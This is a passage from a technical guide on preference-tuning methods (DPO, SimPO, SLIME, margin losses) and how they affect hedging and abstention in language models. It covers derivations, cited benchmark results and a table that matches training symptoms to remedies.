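SLIME had the highest MT-Bench scores, but on Arena-Hard its differences from DPO were close to the margin of error, and DPO scored higher with Llama. In tests on Gemma, removing the likelihood term lowered the MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the softplus term lowered it to 5.74.

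Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's low scores as evidence that it made good responses less likely. A badly chosen setting could also explain those scores, particularly the 0.7. They used one SimPO configuration for all three models, whereas SLIME's exponent was the best of five values they tried on Gemma. SLIME also adds seven settings to tune.

Neither benchmark measures hedging or answer rate, so the results don't show whether SLIME affects either. Judging by its formula, the softplus term would limit how far training lowers the probability of rejected tokens. That would help when a careless rater rejected a direct answer, but it would also protect a stock hedge that raters rejected. A developer who wants to remove an evasive habit should therefore try a small λ<sub>l</sub>, or zero.

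### Pairs labelled by correctness

An answer key can replace the rater's judgement altogether. The developer samples several replies to a question, marks a right one as chosen and a wrong one as rejected, and trains with the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_{\text{right}}) - \beta\rho(y_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

Sounding careful no longer gives a hedge an advantage, because it can't change the label. The method works only for questions with checkable answers, so it can't replace raters for advice, summaries or image descriptions. For images, relabelling by grounding served a similar purpose in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

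Nikazad and Ramanujan's forward training used such pairs and raised accuracy on school maths by 3.5 points, but the model then flagged fewer of its own mistakes. The labels could contribute to such a drop. If a model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, as the models in *Wrong with Confidence* did, the rejected replies will contain more hedges than the chosen ones. Training could then teach the model to hedge less without making it more reliable.

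Training on pairs of right and wrong answers also doesn't penalise evasion, because both replies in each pair commit to an answer. The developer should add pairs in which a right answer is preferred to an evasive reply, and some in which an abstention is preferred to a wrong answer. With suitable weights, these are the pairs from the threshold derivation.

### Whether chosen or rejected responses matter more

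A developer with a limited budget has to decide which half of each pair to improve. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises DPO's loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

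Training makes a kind of reply more likely if it is more common among chosen replies than among rejected ones, whatever the raters' reasons. Suppose 30% of chosen and 20% of rejected replies are evasive, and the reference model evades 20% of the time. The optimal model evades 30% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. If 30% of both chosen and rejected replies were evasive, training would not change the rate. An audit should therefore compare the two shares, because the share among chosen replies alone can't show whether training will raise or lower the rate.

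Pan and colleagues then tested which half matters more in practice. They used a reward model to sort responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels, then tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of those levels.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 78.6% | 58.0% |
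| High / worst | 30.9% | 79.5% | 61.3% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 80.4% | 62.2% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 79.0% | 58.7% |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best quality raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. In a further test with identical chosen responses, a wider quality gap added at most 1.4 points. So it makes sense to spend most of the budget on good chosen responses.

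The advice needs a qualification for hedging. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 2 points, so most of the gain was in judged preference. The "best" responses were also those that a Skywork reward model scored highest, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, trained on the Skywork collection, favoured vague answers. A developer who ranks responses this way could end up with polished but vague answers as the chosen responses. For factual questions, the "best" reply should at least commit to a right answer.

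### When rejected responses help at all

If chosen responses matter most, a developer might train on good responses alone. Sarangi and Sinha asked when adding failures improves on this. They studied a loss that combines a margin with a likelihood term:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta + \log\pi(y_-) - \log\pi(y_+)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi(y_+)$$

Here *y*<sub>+</sub> is a successful reply and *y*<sub>−</sub> is a failed one. A second version measures both log-probabilities relative to the reference model, as DPO does.

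Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, one satisfying users 90% of the time and the other 30%. Its success rate is 60%. Training on successes alone raises this to 75%, because the better reply appears three times as often among the successes and so gets three times the weight. Adding failures can raise it further, but only if the margin is large enough. In this example, the reference version does worse than training on successes alone if the margin is below log(0.9/0.3), about 1.10.

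With an exact answer key, the theoretical advantage disappears. Each complete reply is always right or always wrong, so training on successes already removes every wrong reply. This result assumes unlimited data and a model that reaches the optimum on every prompt, and neither holds in practice. Still, a developer with an answer key should run supervised fine-tuning on right answers as a baseline before trying a preference loss.

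The theory is also relevant to choosing between SimPO and DPO. For the same margin and λ, the version with a reference model does at least as well as the version without one when the starting model already favours the better replies, and the reverse holds when it favours the worse ones. This supports using a reference-free loss to remove an evasive habit that raters dislike, although the proof covers only this margin loss, not SimPO.

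In the retrieval experiments, the loss that combined successes and failures worked best. For the early checkpoint, the average score was 0.684 with the reference version of the combined loss, 0.647 with successes alone and 0.530 without further training. For the final checkpoint, the scores were 0.723, 0.695 and 0.631. The comparison favored the combined loss, because Sarangi and Sinha chose its best settings from a large grid. Training on successes alone also beat both DPO and SimPO at these two checkpoints. A retrieval model cannot hedge, so the experiments support the theory about rewards but don't show how the loss would affect a chatbot's caution.

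### Which change to try first

The table matches symptoms to remedies. The remedies are based on the experiments and arguments above, and most have not been tested as cures for hedging. A developer should make one change at a time and ask the model the same questions after each one, because two changes made together can hide each other's effects.

| Symptom | First change to try | Check that it worked |
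|---|---|---|
| More caveats, but as many committed answers | Add pairs in which a plain right answer beats a hedged right one and a hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one | Hedging falls on right answers but not on wrong ones |
| Fewer answers, but the model is still right when forced to answer | Add pairs in which its own right answers beat evasive replies | Answer rate and overall accuracy both recover |
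| Fewer right answers even when forced | Use an earlier checkpoint, then try a likelihood term on right answers | Forced accuracy returns to the starting model's level |
| Abstention on almost everything under a three-way reward | Lower the threshold, or start by rewarding only right answers | Answer rate stays up on questions that the starting model got right |
| Same abstention rate whatever threshold the prompt states | Stop dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation | Abstention rises with the threshold, and accuracy when answered reaches it |
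| Too many confident wrong answers | Add pairs in which abstaining beats a wrong answer, weighted by *t*/(1−*t*) | The score at the chosen *t* rises on new questions |
| Long, vague replies | Match the lengths of direct and evasive replies in the pairs | Answer rate rises when both models write replies of a set length |
| Replies that end before the answer | Ask for the answer first and raise the token limit before adding a format penalty | Almost no reply reaches the limit, and overall accuracy recovers |
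| Descriptions that mention less of an image | Relabel by grounding, using candidate replies of similar length | Coverage recovers without more hallucination |
| Repeated or unrelated words | Reduce the margin, the learning rate or the number of passes | A person finds no broken text in a sample of fifty replies |
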